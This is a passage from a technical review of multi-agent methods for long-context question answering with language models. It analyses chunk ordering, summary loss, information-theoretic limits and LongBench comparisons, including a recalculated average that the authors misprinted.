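The simplest counterexample is a set of notes that only repeats the question. The workers see the question, so the compressor can copy it, which gives *I*(*Q*; *g*(*X*)) its highest possible value. But "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" contains nothing about the answer, while "Pohamba followed Nujoma" contains nearly all of it despite being further from the question. A worker is unlikely to just copy the question, but it may well write that the text doesn't mention who succeeded the first President of Namibia. That would also score well, and phrases of that kind caused whole chains to collapse in the experiments with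 Chain-of-Agents.

#### A gap in the proof

In an appendix, Joo and colleagues connect the answer to the question through the log-odds. They treat the average log-probability and the average log-odds as interchangeable for ranking compressors, because one rises whenever the other does. That holds for a single answer but not for averages. Suppose that two compressors each handle the same two questions:

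| Compressor | Probability of the correct answers | Average log-probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 and 0.2 | −0.81 | 1.60 |

Compressor A has the higher average log-probability, but B has the higher average log-odds. Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, so B's near-certainty on one question outweighs its failure on the other. A system that maximizes average log-odds could therefore choose notes that preserve less information about the answers.

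The derivation also assumes that the same straight line holds for all texts, questions and compressors, apart from random deviations, but Liu and colleagues proposed their line for one question and one set of documents at a time.

#### From information to embeddings

Even the information about the question is hard to calculate, so the system uses embedding similarity in its place. BGE-M3 belongs to a family of models that learn from pairs of related texts. Training with a method called InfoNCE pulls the vectors of each pair together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. If this training succeeds perfectly, then

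emb(*c*) · emb(*q*) = PMI(*c*, *q*) + *γ*(*q*),

where the dot stands for the inner product of the two vectors and *γ*(*q*) depends only on the question. For any one question *γ* is the same for every candidate, so the closest text is also the one with the highest PMI.

The equation is correct under its assumption, but its PMI differs from the one Liu and colleagues measured. They calculated PMI from the probabilities of a language model that had processed the documents, while the PMI in the equation reflects which texts appeared as pairs in the embedding model's training. The two may agree roughly, but the derivation gives no reason to expect close agreement.

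Joo and colleagues found that their scores fell significantly when they replaced BGE-M3 with a simple average of word vectors. They suggest this is because the average has a weaker link to PMI. But averages of word vectors are also poor embeddings of long texts, which would explain the drop equally well.

#### Choosing one chunk at a time

The system uses a greedy method, taking the chunk that looks best at each step. Ideally, it would try every arrangement and keep the one whose final summaries lie closest to the question, but eight chunks have 40,320 possible orders, which is too many to test when each takes eight worker calls.

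The system's goal concerns the summary that the worker will write, but it has to choose the chunk before that summary exists. So it scores the old summary joined to the full chunk instead. If one sentence in a long chunk answers the question and the rest is about something else, the joined text may score poorly even though a good summary of it would be excellent. Chunk 9, which has many changes of leadership and one useful sentence, is an example.

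It is also unclear how far the current summary guides the choice. Suppose, as a simplification, that the embedding of a joined text is the sum of the embeddings of its parts. The score is then

(*z* · *q* + *c* · *q*) / (|*z* + *c*| |*q*|),

with each letter now standing for a vector. The term *z* · *q* is the same for all candidates. A chunk gains if it is close to the question. If it resembles the summary, |*z* + *c*| is larger, which lowers a positive score. A chunk would therefore get no credit for mentioning Nujoma when the summary does too, and might even lose by it. Real embedding models are more complicated than this, and Joo and colleagues did get worse results when they left the summary out of the score. But the comparison is always with the question, which never mentions Nujoma.

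A chain also continues to the end of its group after the useful chunks run out, so the last few workers may add little and may make a good summary worse.

Joo and colleagues measured how close the final notes were to the question. Notes from Graph of Agents were closer on average than the passages RAG selected or the summaries from the fixed chain, and their closeness varied the least. The greedy method therefore reaches its target reasonably well. This doesn't show that closeness is a good target, since notes that repeated the question would have been closer still. Graph of Agents is better understood as a sensible heuristic than as the solution to an optimization problem, and the evidence for it is its scores, which were higher on average than those of the fixed chain.

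### Chow-Liu ordering

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on COSMIR, address only the reading order in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*. Their method computes the full order before the first worker starts, then runs an ordinary chain with the usual prompts.

It first embeds the chunks and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair (496 pairs for 32 chunks). It then builds a maximum spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the chunks without forming a loop and has the highest possible total similarity. One way to build the tree is to go through the pairs from most to least similar, adding each link unless it would close a loop.

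For example, a text might have five chunks. Chunk 1 states that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, chunks 2 and 3 are about copper mining, chunk 4 identifies Nujoma as the first President of Namibia, and chunk 5 describes how Namibia became independent. The similarities are invented, and the pairs not listed are less similar than those listed.

| Pair of chunks | Similarity | Added to the tree |
|---|---|---|
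| 4 and 5 | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 0.6 | yes |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | no, because both already connect to 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | yes |

The chunk most similar to the question, here probably chunk 4, becomes the root of the tree. The chain reads the root first, then the chunks directly linked to it, then the chunks linked to those, and so on. This breadth-first traversal gives the order 4, 1, 5, 3, 2, with chunks 1 and 5 interchangeable. A chain in page order would have reached Pohamba before it had any evidence that Nujoma mattered. In the new order, the worker on chunk 1 already has Nujoma in its summary.

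This method can find such connections more directly than Graph of Agents because it compares the chunks with one another. Chunk 1 comes early here because it resembles chunk 4, whether or not it resembles the question. But the two chunks must be similar overall, and a shared name in one sentence of a long chunk may not be enough.

The tree doesn't depend on the question, so a developer can build it once for each text and only has to choose a new root for each question. But the method doesn't shorten the chain. With 32 chunks, it still needs 32 worker calls in sequence, and 31 workers rewrite the notes on the root, which is likely to be one of the most relevant chunks.

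#### What the theorem covers

The name comes from a 1968 paper in which Chow and Liu showed how to approximate the joint distribution of many variables with a simpler one whose direct dependencies form a tree. The best approximation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions), uses the tree whose links have the highest total mutual information.

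Gupta and colleagues treat the chunks as random variables whose joint distribution reflects how pieces of evidence occur together across similar questions. They can't estimate the mutual information reliably, so they use cosine similarity instead. The procedure still finds the tree with the highest total similarity, but Chow and Liu's guarantee no longer applies.

The theorem concerns how well a tree approximates a distribution, and a tree by itself has no beginning or end, so the theorem would not determine a reading order even with exact mutual information. Starting near the question and working outwards is a separate and plausible choice. Gupta and colleagues justify it by the need to keep related chunks close together in the sequence, which it does only in part. If the root has ten neighbours and each of these has one further neighbour, the chain reads all ten before it goes any deeper,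 so a chunk linked to the first of the ten is read ten steps after it.

Gupta and colleagues' model of the chain also includes two assumptions about the summary, which they call the memory. Each version contains everything that later updates need from the earlier chunks, and the last version contains everything that the answer needs. If this were true for every order, the order wouldn't matter. They acknowledge that these are modelling abstractions and not guarantees about how language models behave. Their simpler and more useful argument is that each worker has to decide what to keep in a limited summary, and decides better if the related chunks have come first. In their experiments, the new order beat page order throughout.

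### Changing the questions instead of the order

PARSER, the system that Li and colleagues timed against MemAgent, deals with awkwardly placed facts without choosing a reading order. Like LongAgent, it keeps the division of the text fixed and has a lead agent send new questions to all the readers in each round. PARSER allows up to 12 rounds. Once the reader of chunk 2 has reported Nujoma, the lead agent can name him in the next question, and the reader of chunk 9 can then look for information about him.

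LongAgent's weak point was that it did not split questions reliably. Li and colleagues train the lead agent to split questions by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final answer matches the correct one. The readers have a much easier task, so an ordinary small model does it without further training. On HotpotQA questions with 896,000 tokens of text to read, a version with a 4-billion-parameter lead agent was 12 percentage points more accurate than the best trained chain in the comparison.

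Every round covers the whole text again, as in LongAgent, but the server can store the processed chunks between rounds, which avoids much of the repeated work. Most readers find nothing and write only a few words to decline. The number of sequential steps depends on how many hops the question has, whereas in Graph of Agents it depends on the size of the largest group.

### Teams designed for short problems

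Several other systems design a team for each question, some with much more freedom than Graph of Agents. Their developers tested them on problems short enough for every agent to read in full, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice science questions. No agent has text that the others lack, so good results on these problems are little evidence about forgetting or context loss.

ARG-Designer, which Li, Liu and colleagues describe in *Assemble Your Crew*, builds its team one agent at a time. For each agent, a small trained model uses the problem to select a role from a list, such as mathematical analyst or programming expert, and selects which earlier agents should send it their output. The model also determines when to stop adding agents. It learns from teams that solved their problems, first large, densely connected ones and then smaller ones. On six sets of problems, its teams averaged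 92.78%, compared with 85.33% for randomly linked agents, 84.53% for a fixed chain of agents and 80.80% for a single call.

In *S-DAG*, Dong, Lin and colleagues choose a different language model for each subject that a question involves. One of their example questions, how much more light a telescope gathers than the pupil of an eye, draws on mathematics, physics and some biology. A trained network identifies the subjects and decides which ones support which. The system then assigns each subject to whichever of 14 small models has the best record in it, and passes the answers from the supporting subjects to the main ones. The teams averaged 59.73% on three sets of questions, about the same as the 60.08% averaged by a much larger model with 72 billion parameters.

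Yun, Peng and colleagues (2026) use the hyphenated name *Graph-of-Agents* for a system unrelated to the one by Joo and colleagues. It uses descriptions of six language models' strengths to select the most suitable ones, ranks their answers by relevance, and passes messages from the more relevant models to the less relevant ones and back. It doesn't divide up a text. With three selected models, it did better than earlier systems that used all six.

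## Theory: what is lost when agents read parts and pass on summaries

Agents that divide up a long text depend on one another's notes, and information theory sets a limit on how good those notes can be. Communication complexity, the study of how much several parties must tell one another to solve a problem together, sets a minimum on how many messages the agents need. Neither theory describes language models closely, but together they explain fairly well which questions suit which arrangement of agents.

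### The data processing inequality

Let *X* be the text, *Y* the correct answer and *M* the notes that the agents make from the text. If the agents have no other source, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, as before. This is the data processing inequality: a summary cannot hold more information about the answer than the text it came from. The two sides are equal when the notes keep everything that bears on the answer. For the Namibia question, a note that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, the first President, loses nothing, even though it leaves out the rest of the book.

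*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues for a single agent when computing budgets are equal, because the best possible reader of the full text does at least as well as the best possible reader of notes on it. A reader with the full text could write the same notes and answer from them alone.

Missing information also sets a minimum error rate, by a standard result called Fano's inequality. Suppose 1,024 answers are equally likely, so the initial uncertainty is 10 bits, and the notes supply 4 of those bits. With 6 bits missing, even a perfect manager is wrong at least (6 − 1)/10, or 50%, of the time.

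In a chain, the loss can happen at every step. A later summary may well contain more about the answer than an earlier one, because each worker adds a chunk. But what the summaries hold about chunk 1 can only stay the same or shrink. With the other chunks held fixed,

*I*(*c*₁; *S*₁) ≥ *I*(*c*₁; *S*₂) ≥ … ≥ *I*(*c*₁; *S*ₗ).

If worker 5 drops the line about Nujoma, no later worker can restore it unless another chunk repeats the fact.

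With parallel workers, each chunk loses information only once, though context loss can make that one loss larger.

The inequality holds for every arrangement of agents, fixed or input-dependent, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also concerns only the information present, which a model may not be able to use fully. A model that reads 100,000 tokens poorly can do worse than one that reads 200 tokens of good notes. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) derives a ceiling on accuracy for the single reader too. A model writes a limited number of tokens in one pass, and each token carries limited information, so there is a limit to how much scattered evidence the model can combine. Several calls in sequence can get around this limit.

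### Do workers need earlier context?

Joo and colleagues use the data processing inequality to argue that parallel workers are fundamentally inferior to workers that receive context. A parallel worker's note depends only on chunk *i*, while a contextual worker's note also depends on the chunks before it, so the contextual worker can resolve an ambiguous name or skip what an earlier note already covers.

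A worker can always ignore extra context, so the best possible worker with context is at least as good as the best possible worker without it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example of how much a worker can lose by judging its own material in isolation. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop delivered. There are two types, both equally likely. If each agent reports only the probability that the order and the delivery match, both correctly report 50% whatever they have seen, so even together the reports give no information about whether the two match. If the agents report the types instead, anyone who reads both reports can tell for certain.

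Agents can avoid this failure without seeing each other's context if they pass on facts instead of judgments. Chu and Shen tested this with 60 combinations of orders and products that differed in connector, capacity and temperature rating. With each of three models, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while using a fixed rule to forward the specifications to a final reader gave 60. For the Namibia question, it likewise matters whether worker 9 is asked to judge if its chunk answers the question or to list the successions it finds.

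Sometimes it is enough for agents to pass on only probabilities. In another test, three agents each had an independent sensor reading about a faulty machine, and a simple formula recovered the exact joint probability from their separate estimates. Parallel workers can safely handle facts that each count as evidence on their own, but not facts that mean something only in combination.

Joo and colleagues also compare parallel workers with an idealized chain. In their formula, the manager receives a note from every contextual worker, whereas a real chain passes on only the last summary. If each of five chunks contains 200 tokens of essential evidence, five parallel workers can pass on all 1,000 tokens, but a chain with a limit of 256 tokens per summary can't. The contextual worker in the formula also sees the earlier chunks in full, while a worker in a real chain sees only a summary of them.

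As stated, the argument implies that one long chain should work better than Graph of Agents, because workers in Graph of Agents get no context from other groups. Joo and colleagues attribute the weaker results of a single chain to forgetting, but their comparison with parallel workers doesn't account for it. LongAgent is also a poor example of a system without context, because the leader's later questions can include what other members have found.

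### An illustration with 32 chunks

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between forgetting and context loss.

Suppose that a text has 32 chunks and that a fact in a summary survives each later rewriting with probability 0.95. In a single chain, a fact from the first chunk goes through 31 rewritings, so it survives with probability 0.95³¹, or 0.20. Splitting the chunks into groups of eight shortens each chain to seven rewritings and raises that probability to 0.95⁷, or 0.70.

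They also separate facts that belong together. If two related facts lie in different chunks at random, and the system divides the 32 chunks into four groups of eight without regard to content, only 7 of the 31 chunks that could hold the second fact are in the same group as the first, so the two facts share a group about 23% of the time.

To combine the two effects, suppose that context loss is total, meaning that a worker leaves out the second fact unless the summary it receives contains the first. Once a worker has both facts, it joins them into one statement, which the chain carries to the end. In the comparison case, the question names both subjects, as with Einstein and Lincoln. Each worker then recognizes its own fact, but the two facts have to survive separately. Averaged over all placements, the chance that the manager gets what it needs is as follows.

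| Arrangement | Second fact depends on the first | Question names both subjects |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, random order | 18% | 25% |
| One chain, facts in the right order | 37% | 25% |
| Four groups, random grouping and order | 9% | 71% |
| Four groups, facts together, random order | 39% | 71% |
| Four groups, facts together and in the right order | 78% | 71% |
| 32 parallel workers | 0% | 100% |

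For dependent facts, random groups do only half as well as the single chain, despite much less forgetting. With a random order inside the groups, the two chunks must land in the same group about 47% of the time to match the chain. If the order is always right, 24% is enough, which is hardly more than chance. Under these assumptions, a good reading order is as valuable as a good grouping, and the large gains come from having both.

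Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. Some parallel workers will report the second fact anyway, and many texts state an important fact more than once. The survival rate is also not fixed. At 0.95 per rewrite, almost no facts would survive the 700 rewrites in MemAgent's longest test, yet the trained model still answered 71% of the questions, which suggests a survival rate above 0.999. A worker can copy a fact when it is clearly important, so the facts that get lost are probably mostly those whose use is not yet clear.

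### Three places where accuracy is lost

In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analyse a system in which parallel workers read chunks of a text and a manager combines their notes. They separate the total loss into losses from splitting the text, combining the notes and reading the chunks. They define these three losses through a series of scores, each a little more realistic than the last. The scores in this example are invented.

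| Situation | Score | Ratio to the line above | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 1.00 | | |
| Best possible manager, ideal notes | 0.80 | 0.80 | splitting |
| Actual manager, ideal notes | 0.72 | 0.90 | combining |
| Actual manager, actual notes | 0.54 | 0.75 | local reading |

Ideal notes are the best that workers could write within the required format and length. Xu and colleagues call each ratio a fidelity, and the fidelity of the whole system is the product of the three:

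*ρ*(system) = *ρ*(splitting) × *ρ*(combining) × *ρ*(local reading).

In the example this is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54. If we define each loss as −log *ρ*, the three losses add up to the total loss.

The equation is true by definition, because the intermediate scores cancel. It helps sort errors, but nobody can observe ideal notes or the best possible manager, so Xu and colleagues have to infer the sizes of the losses, mainly by varying chunk length. The definition also doesn't settle what counts as context loss. If a real worker's note on chunk 9 fails to mention Pohamba, that is a reading error if the ideal note may draw on knowledge of chunk 2, and a loss from splitting if it may not. The equation has no term for forgetting, since no parallel worker rewrites another's notes.

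#### When dividing the text wins

Xu and colleagues use the decomposition to argue that, once a text is long enough, dividing it among weaker workers must beat giving it all to a single strong model. They assume that the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, and that the divided system's loss per chunk, including any loss from splitting and combining, stays below a fixed limit. The divided system's total loss then grows at most linearly, so beyond some length it is smaller than the single model's.

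For example, measure length *T* in units of 10,000 tokens, and let the single model's loss be 0.01*T*² and the divided system's 0.1*T*. The losses are equal at 100,000 tokens. At 50,000, the single model has the lower loss, 0.25 against 0.5. At 200,000, the divided system does, 2 against 4. But a loss of 2 means a fidelity of only 14%, so a system can have the lower loss and still be of little use.

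The conclusion follows almost directly from the two assumptions, and both can fail. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the single model's loss can't grow forever. The manager is also a language model, and as the number of chunks rises, the notes it receives eventually become too long for it to read reliably. Xu and colleagues exclude this by assumption, or by using several layers of managers. The result also doesn't give the threshold, which depends on the model and the task.

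Their measurements support the first assumption for some models. When Llama 3.1 70B looked up values in a list of random pairs, its accuracy was 100% at 32,000 tokens, 91% at 64,000 and 15% at 128,000. The last doubling increased its loss about twentyfold. GPT-4o scored 100% at every length, so its threshold for this task, if it has one, is above 128,000 tokens. These models are from 2024, and the threshold is probably higher for current ones.

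#### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues then gave several models texts of 128,000 tokens, either whole or in chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Within each system, the workers and the manager used the same model. The score for summaries is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. All scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Task | GPT-4o mini: whole text | GPT-4o mini: best chunk size | Llama 3.1 70B: whole text | Llama 3.1 70B: best chunk size |
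|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Find the *k*th largest or smallest number | 11 | 55 | 9 | 57 |
| Answer open questions (F1) | 23 | 42 | 56 | 63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 31 | 48 | 23 | 46 |
| Summarize a book (ROUGE) | 13 | 15 | 19 | 28 |
| Name a masked character | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

Dividing the text helped on five of the six tasks, sometimes by a large margin. On the number task, both weaker models, reading the list in chunks, also beat GPT-4o, which scored 33 reading the whole list. The results in the columns for the best chunk size are somewhat inflated because the size was chosen after the scores were known. But in a separate test on open questions and summaries, trying each size on ten documents was enough to find one that scored within a point of the best.

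Character inference is the exception. The model reads a long script in which one character's name is hidden and has to work out who it is. The clues lie in who speaks to whom and who mentions whom across many scenes. A worker with one scene may see the masked character speak without knowing which other scenes would identify them. Llama's accuracy rose with chunk size, from 4% with 1,000 tokens to 7% with 16,000 and 17% with 64,000, when only about two workers shared the script. Both models also scored below 20% on the whole script, so the task was hard for them even when the text was not divided. The decline with smaller chunks is therefore better evidence of context loss than the comparison in the table.

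On open questions, Llama did best with medium-sized chunks. Its F1 was 44 with chunks of 1,000 tokens, 63 with 16,000 and 41 with 64,000. This fits the idea that short chunks lose context while long ones are read poorly. But Llama scored 56 on the whole text, which doesn't fit, since a still longer input should have scored below 41. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens did not help, and with 16,000-token chunks the F1 fell to 54, so cuts in awkward places are unlikely to be the main problem.

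#### What the planner changes

The systems also have a planner, a model that reads the task and writes instructions for the workers and the manager. In the number task, suppose the question is which number is the second smallest, and one chunk contains 3, 8 and 9 and the other 4, 6 and 7. If each worker answers the question for its own chunk, the manager receives only 8 and 6 and cannot find the correct answer, 4. The planner instead tells each worker to return its two smallest numbers, so the manager receives 3, 8, 4 and 6 and can find the 4.

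On this task and the multiple-choice questions, the planner's instructions gave visibly better results than simple manual ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller loss from combining. But the planner changes the workers' notes as well as the manager's instructions, so by their definitions part of the gain comes from reducing the other two losses.

A planner can also make the results worse. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks what people will wear to a graduation. The planner tells each worker to focus on one of the four options but doesn't say which, so a worker might ignore evidence about the right one. The roles in this system depend on the task, and a bad plan loses information before the workers start reading.

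### How many messages a task needs

Xu and colleagues study how much accuracy a given system loses, while Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study what any system needs to solve a task without error. They divide an input of *N* items equally among *w* agents. Each agent is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, simplified so that each attention head looks at exactly one position at a time. They measure the total number of steps, the number of messages between agents, and the depth, which is the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another. Each message is a single token, so longer text counts as several messages.

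| Task | Messages | Sequential depth | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant | *w* |
| State tracking | *w* | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *N* |
| *k*-hop reasoning | *k* | *k* | *wk* |

The entries leave out constant factors and show only how the quantities grow. Any number of agents from 1 to *N* can solve each task in principle, so the minimum in practice depends on how much fits in one agent's window.

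**Recall** means finding the value for a given key, such as the birth date of a person named in the question. Each agent searches its own part of the text, and the one that finds the key reports the value. Adding agents lets the system handle a longer text without increasing the number of useful messages or the waiting time, so recall is ideal for agents working in parallel.

**State tracking** means following something through a long series of changes. The simplest example is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones has an even or odd number of ones. Another is who has the ring in a story after many people have passed it on. Every part of the input can change the result, so every agent has to send at least one message. But the team finishes faster than a single agent would. With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, each agent works through 32 bits, and then the agents combine their results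 in pairs over five rounds. This takes about 37 steps instead of 1,024.

An input-dependent reading order can cause errors when the answer depends on the order of events. For example, who ends up with a ring depends on the order in which people pass it on, whereas the parity of a set of bits is the same in any order. A system that sorts chunks by similarity has to keep track of their original positions, or it will get such questions wrong even if it loses none of the content.

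***k*-hop reasoning** means following *k* facts, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a procedure much like LongAgent's and PARSER's, in which a manager asks every worker about one hop at a time. This takes *k* rounds, and adding agents does not reduce that number.

The proof that this is close to optimal uses two agents, with the needed facts split alternately between them. They must exchange a number of bits proportional to *k*. One token carries at most about log(*N* + *k*) bits, so the depth must be at least proportional to *k*/log(*N* + *k*). Rizvi-Martel and colleagues state the limit on messages without this logarithm, but since the argument is based on bits, that limit seems to need the same logarithmic factor.

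Two general results put the table in perspective. One agent can imitate any team with the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor, by taking each member's turn itself. And a team can save time only if it sends more messages as it grows. Dividing a text therefore makes it fit into small windows, and sometimes shortens the wait, but in this model it never reduces the number of steps. (The steps are tokens that agents write or receive. They do not include the attention operations for reading, where a chain does save work.)

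#### Tests with language models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested their procedures mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared them with a vote among eight agents that each read the full input. They call one of the other systems Chain-of-Agents, but in the recall and parity tests its workers read their chunks independently and report to a manager. Those results therefore apply to parallel workers and can't show how well a chain retains information.

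The recall test used a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, hidden in a long series of essays. The vote became less accurate as the text grew, while the accuracy of workers with 2,000-token chunks stayed the same. On short lists of keys and values, the vote was about as accurate as these workers and sometimes more so, possibly because workers whose chunks lacked the right key invented a value.

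On parity, with strings of up to 512 bits, combining results step by step in a tree did best, and its lead grew with length. Yet the tree has a weakness of its own, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also calculate. If it makes *M* calls and each is wrong with probability *ε*, the final answer is wrong with probability

[1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^*M*] / 2.

For 256 bits, with four inputs per call, *M* is 85. A 1% error rate per call then makes the final answer wrong 41% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because each additional call can introduce an error, an arrangement that is optimal for perfect agents can be a poor choice for unreliable ones.

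The experiment on *k*-hop reasoning shows the same tension. The agents had up to 500 facts of the form "Paula is the boss of Mary" and answered questions that took 4 to 20 hops. Asking one hop at a time generally beat the vote, and its advantage grew with the number of hops, but the vote sometimes won at four hops. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that at this length the risk of an error in some round outweighed the difficulty of searching all the facts at once. They did not test a chain that reads the facts once from beginning to end, so the implications of their work for such a chain are theoretical.

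### Facts in the wrong order

The result most relevant to a one-pass chain concerns a problem called INDEX. One party has a table with *K* entries, each 0 or 1, and the other knows which entry they need. If only the party with the table can send messages, it has to send a number of bits proportional to *K*, since the other party might need any entry. If the other party can send a message first, it needs about log₂ *K* bits to name the entry, and the reply takes one bit. For 1,024 entries, this reduces the total from roughly 1,024 bits to 11.

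This is the Namibia example with the two chunks swapped. Worker 2 then has to pass worker 9 every succession that might matter. With the chunks in the right order, the workers only have to pass one name along the chain.

The wrong order therefore does not always cause failure. If a succession takes 10 tokens, a 256-token summary can hold about 25 of them. If the chunk contains ten successions, worker 2 can list them all, and worker 9 will find Pohamba in the list if workers 3 to 8 have kept it. If the chunk contains 100, worker 2 can keep only about a quarter of them, even if it records nothing else. Each further hop in the wrong order adds another list that the summary must hold.

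Chu and Shen tested the INDEX problem with language models, using repair manuals that stated for each error code whether a machine needed service. Half of the manuals had 16 codes and half had 64, and messages could have at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual had to send its entries without knowing which code the question was about, two Qwen models each got 74 of 100 cases right, where a guess is right half the time. When the other agent named the code first, both models got all 100 right. If the agent with the manual already knew the code, having the other agent name it first did not help.

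The advantage also disappeared when a program compressed the whole manual into a code short enough to fit in the message. A summary in ordinary language can't be that short, but a terse list of names will still hold more candidates than full sentences. Compression leaves some of the work to the reader. With 1,024 entries, the whole compressed manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until it had more room to reason.

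Asking first can also fail, as it did with LongAgent's small leader. A small Gemma model left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right, compared with 37 when the manual's owner simply sent what fitted.

A chain can also handle facts that appear in the wrong order by rereading the text. It needs a new pass each time the next fact lies earlier in the text than the one before it. For *k* facts in random order, it needs 1 + (*k* − 1)/2 passes on average, or 1.5 for two facts and 2.5 for four, and never more than *k*. MemReread's limit of three rereadings is therefore enough for four hops in any order, provided that the model generates the right question each time. With 32 chunks, 2.5 passes take 80 sequential calls. Sending four questions in turn to 32 parallel workers takes 128 worker calls, but with enough hardware the delay is only four rounds of worker calls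 plus the lead agent's own calls.

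## Benchmark comparisons on questions over one or many documents

Joo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between a fixed chain and an input-dependent structure. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on all six LongBench question sets, and limited each model call to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. They compared Graph of Agents, always with four groups, against Chain-of-Agents, RAG and the plain model, which received only the beginning and end of any text that didn't fit. Each score is the average F1 of three runs. The two agent systems used the same worker instructions and nearly the same manager instructions, so prompts are unlikely to explain a large difference between their scores.

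| Model and window | Plain model | RAG | Chain-of-Agents | Graph of Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2,000 tokens | 43.86 | 43.18 | 38.54 | 48.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 48.12 | 45.83 | 46.08 | 49.18 |
| Qwen3 8B, 2,000 tokens | 37.65 | 42.41 | 39.47 | 42.06 |
| Qwen3 8B, 8,000 tokens | 45.05 | 47.29 | 44.81 | 44.90 |

### An average that does not add up

The last figure in the table was recalculated. Joo and colleagues print 48.98, but the six scores in that row (15.82, 54.56, 41.01, 57.87, 63.37 and 36.75) average 44.90. The averages in the other 17 rows of their results match the scores, so in this row either the average or at least one score is wrong. If 48.98 is right, the six scores are 24.5 points too low in total.

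The difference changes the ranking for Qwen3 with an 8,000-token window. A score of 48.98 makes Graph of Agents the best system, while 44.90 puts it level with the chain and more than two points behind RAG. Joo and colleagues write that their system consistently beats all the others with the same window, but their own averages put RAG slightly ahead for Qwen3 with 2,000 tokens.

The overall gains also need correcting. Joo and colleagues report improvements of 5.7% over RAG and 16.35% over the chain. Their printed averages give the same gain over RAG but only 11.8% over the chain. The 16.35% figure may come from the 2,000-token windows alone, which give 16.3%. With 44.90 in place of 48.98, the gains fall to 3.4% over RAG and 9.4% over the chain.

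### Many documents and single documents

Most of Graph of Agents' advantage over Chain-of-Agents comes from the question sets with many documents. The table gives the F1 of Graph of Agents minus that of Chain-of-Agents.

| Question set | Llama, 2,000 | Llama, 8,000 | Qwen3, 2,000 | Qwen3, 8,000 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +8.6 | 0.0 | +11.9 | +5.4 | +6.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | +17.0 | +2.8 | −3.4 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
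| MuSiQue | +18.7 | +6.7 | +10.6 | +12.3 | +12.1 |
| NarrativeQA | +8.2 | +8.2 | −3.0 | −6.5 | +1.7 |
| Qasper | +6.9 | +1.2 | +0.6 | −2.6 | +1.5 |
| MultiFieldQA | +1.4 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −8.2 | −2.1 |

The mean gain is 7.5 points on the three sets with many documents and 0.4 on the three with single documents. Even if all the missing 24.5 points in the faulty row belonged to the single-document sets, the gain there would be only 2.4, so the contrast doesn't depend on how the row is corrected. The 0.4 is the average of a 4.3-point gain for Llama and a 3.5-point loss for Qwen3.

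MuSiQue is the only dataset on which Graph of Agents won in all four cases, and its mean gain there was by far the largest. A chain that reads in page order should also do worst on MuSiQue, because the facts strictly depend on one another and appear in random order.

But a better reading order can't explain all of the gain on MuSiQue. With 8,000-token windows, each of a text's two or three chunks can have its own group, leaving no order to choose. Parallel workers therefore beat a very short chain by 6.7 and 12.3 points. At this length, the chain apparently lost more by rewriting, or by giving the manager one summary instead of two or three, than the parallel workers lost by lacking context.

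Many 2WikiMultihopQA texts fit into one 8,000-token chunk, so the two systems do almost the same thing and their scores are close. Only the NarrativeQA texts are long enough for reading order to matter much with this window, and on those texts Llama gained 8.2 points and Qwen3 lost 6.5.

Evidence that the order itself helps must therefore come mainly from the tests with 2,000-token windows. In those tests, Graph of Agents won five of the six many-document comparisons, several by more than ten points, but its manager also received up to four times as many tokens of notes.

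Joo and colleagues report that the difference on many-document questions is statistically significant, with *p* of about 0.006 in a paired *t*-test. The 12 comparisons, from two models, two windows and three question sets, reuse the same questions, so they are not independent. The same test on the mean gain for each question set, taken from the table, gives a *p* of about 0.09. Three question sets are too few to show that the advantage would extend to others.

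### RAG and the plain model

Graph of Agents scored 4.4 points higher than RAG on the sets with many documents and 1.4 points lower on the others. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared for Llama with 8,000 tokens, where Graph of Agents scored lower than RAG on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

The plain model's scores cast some doubt on the chain as a baseline. Plain Llama scored 30.33 on MuSiQue when given 2,000 tokens, about an eighth of an average text, while the chain scored 19.96 after processing the whole text. Zhang and colleagues had reached 37.09 on MuSiQue with their own version of the chain and a different model. A small model with generic instructions may be bad at keeping a running summary, which would make its chain fairly easy to beat.

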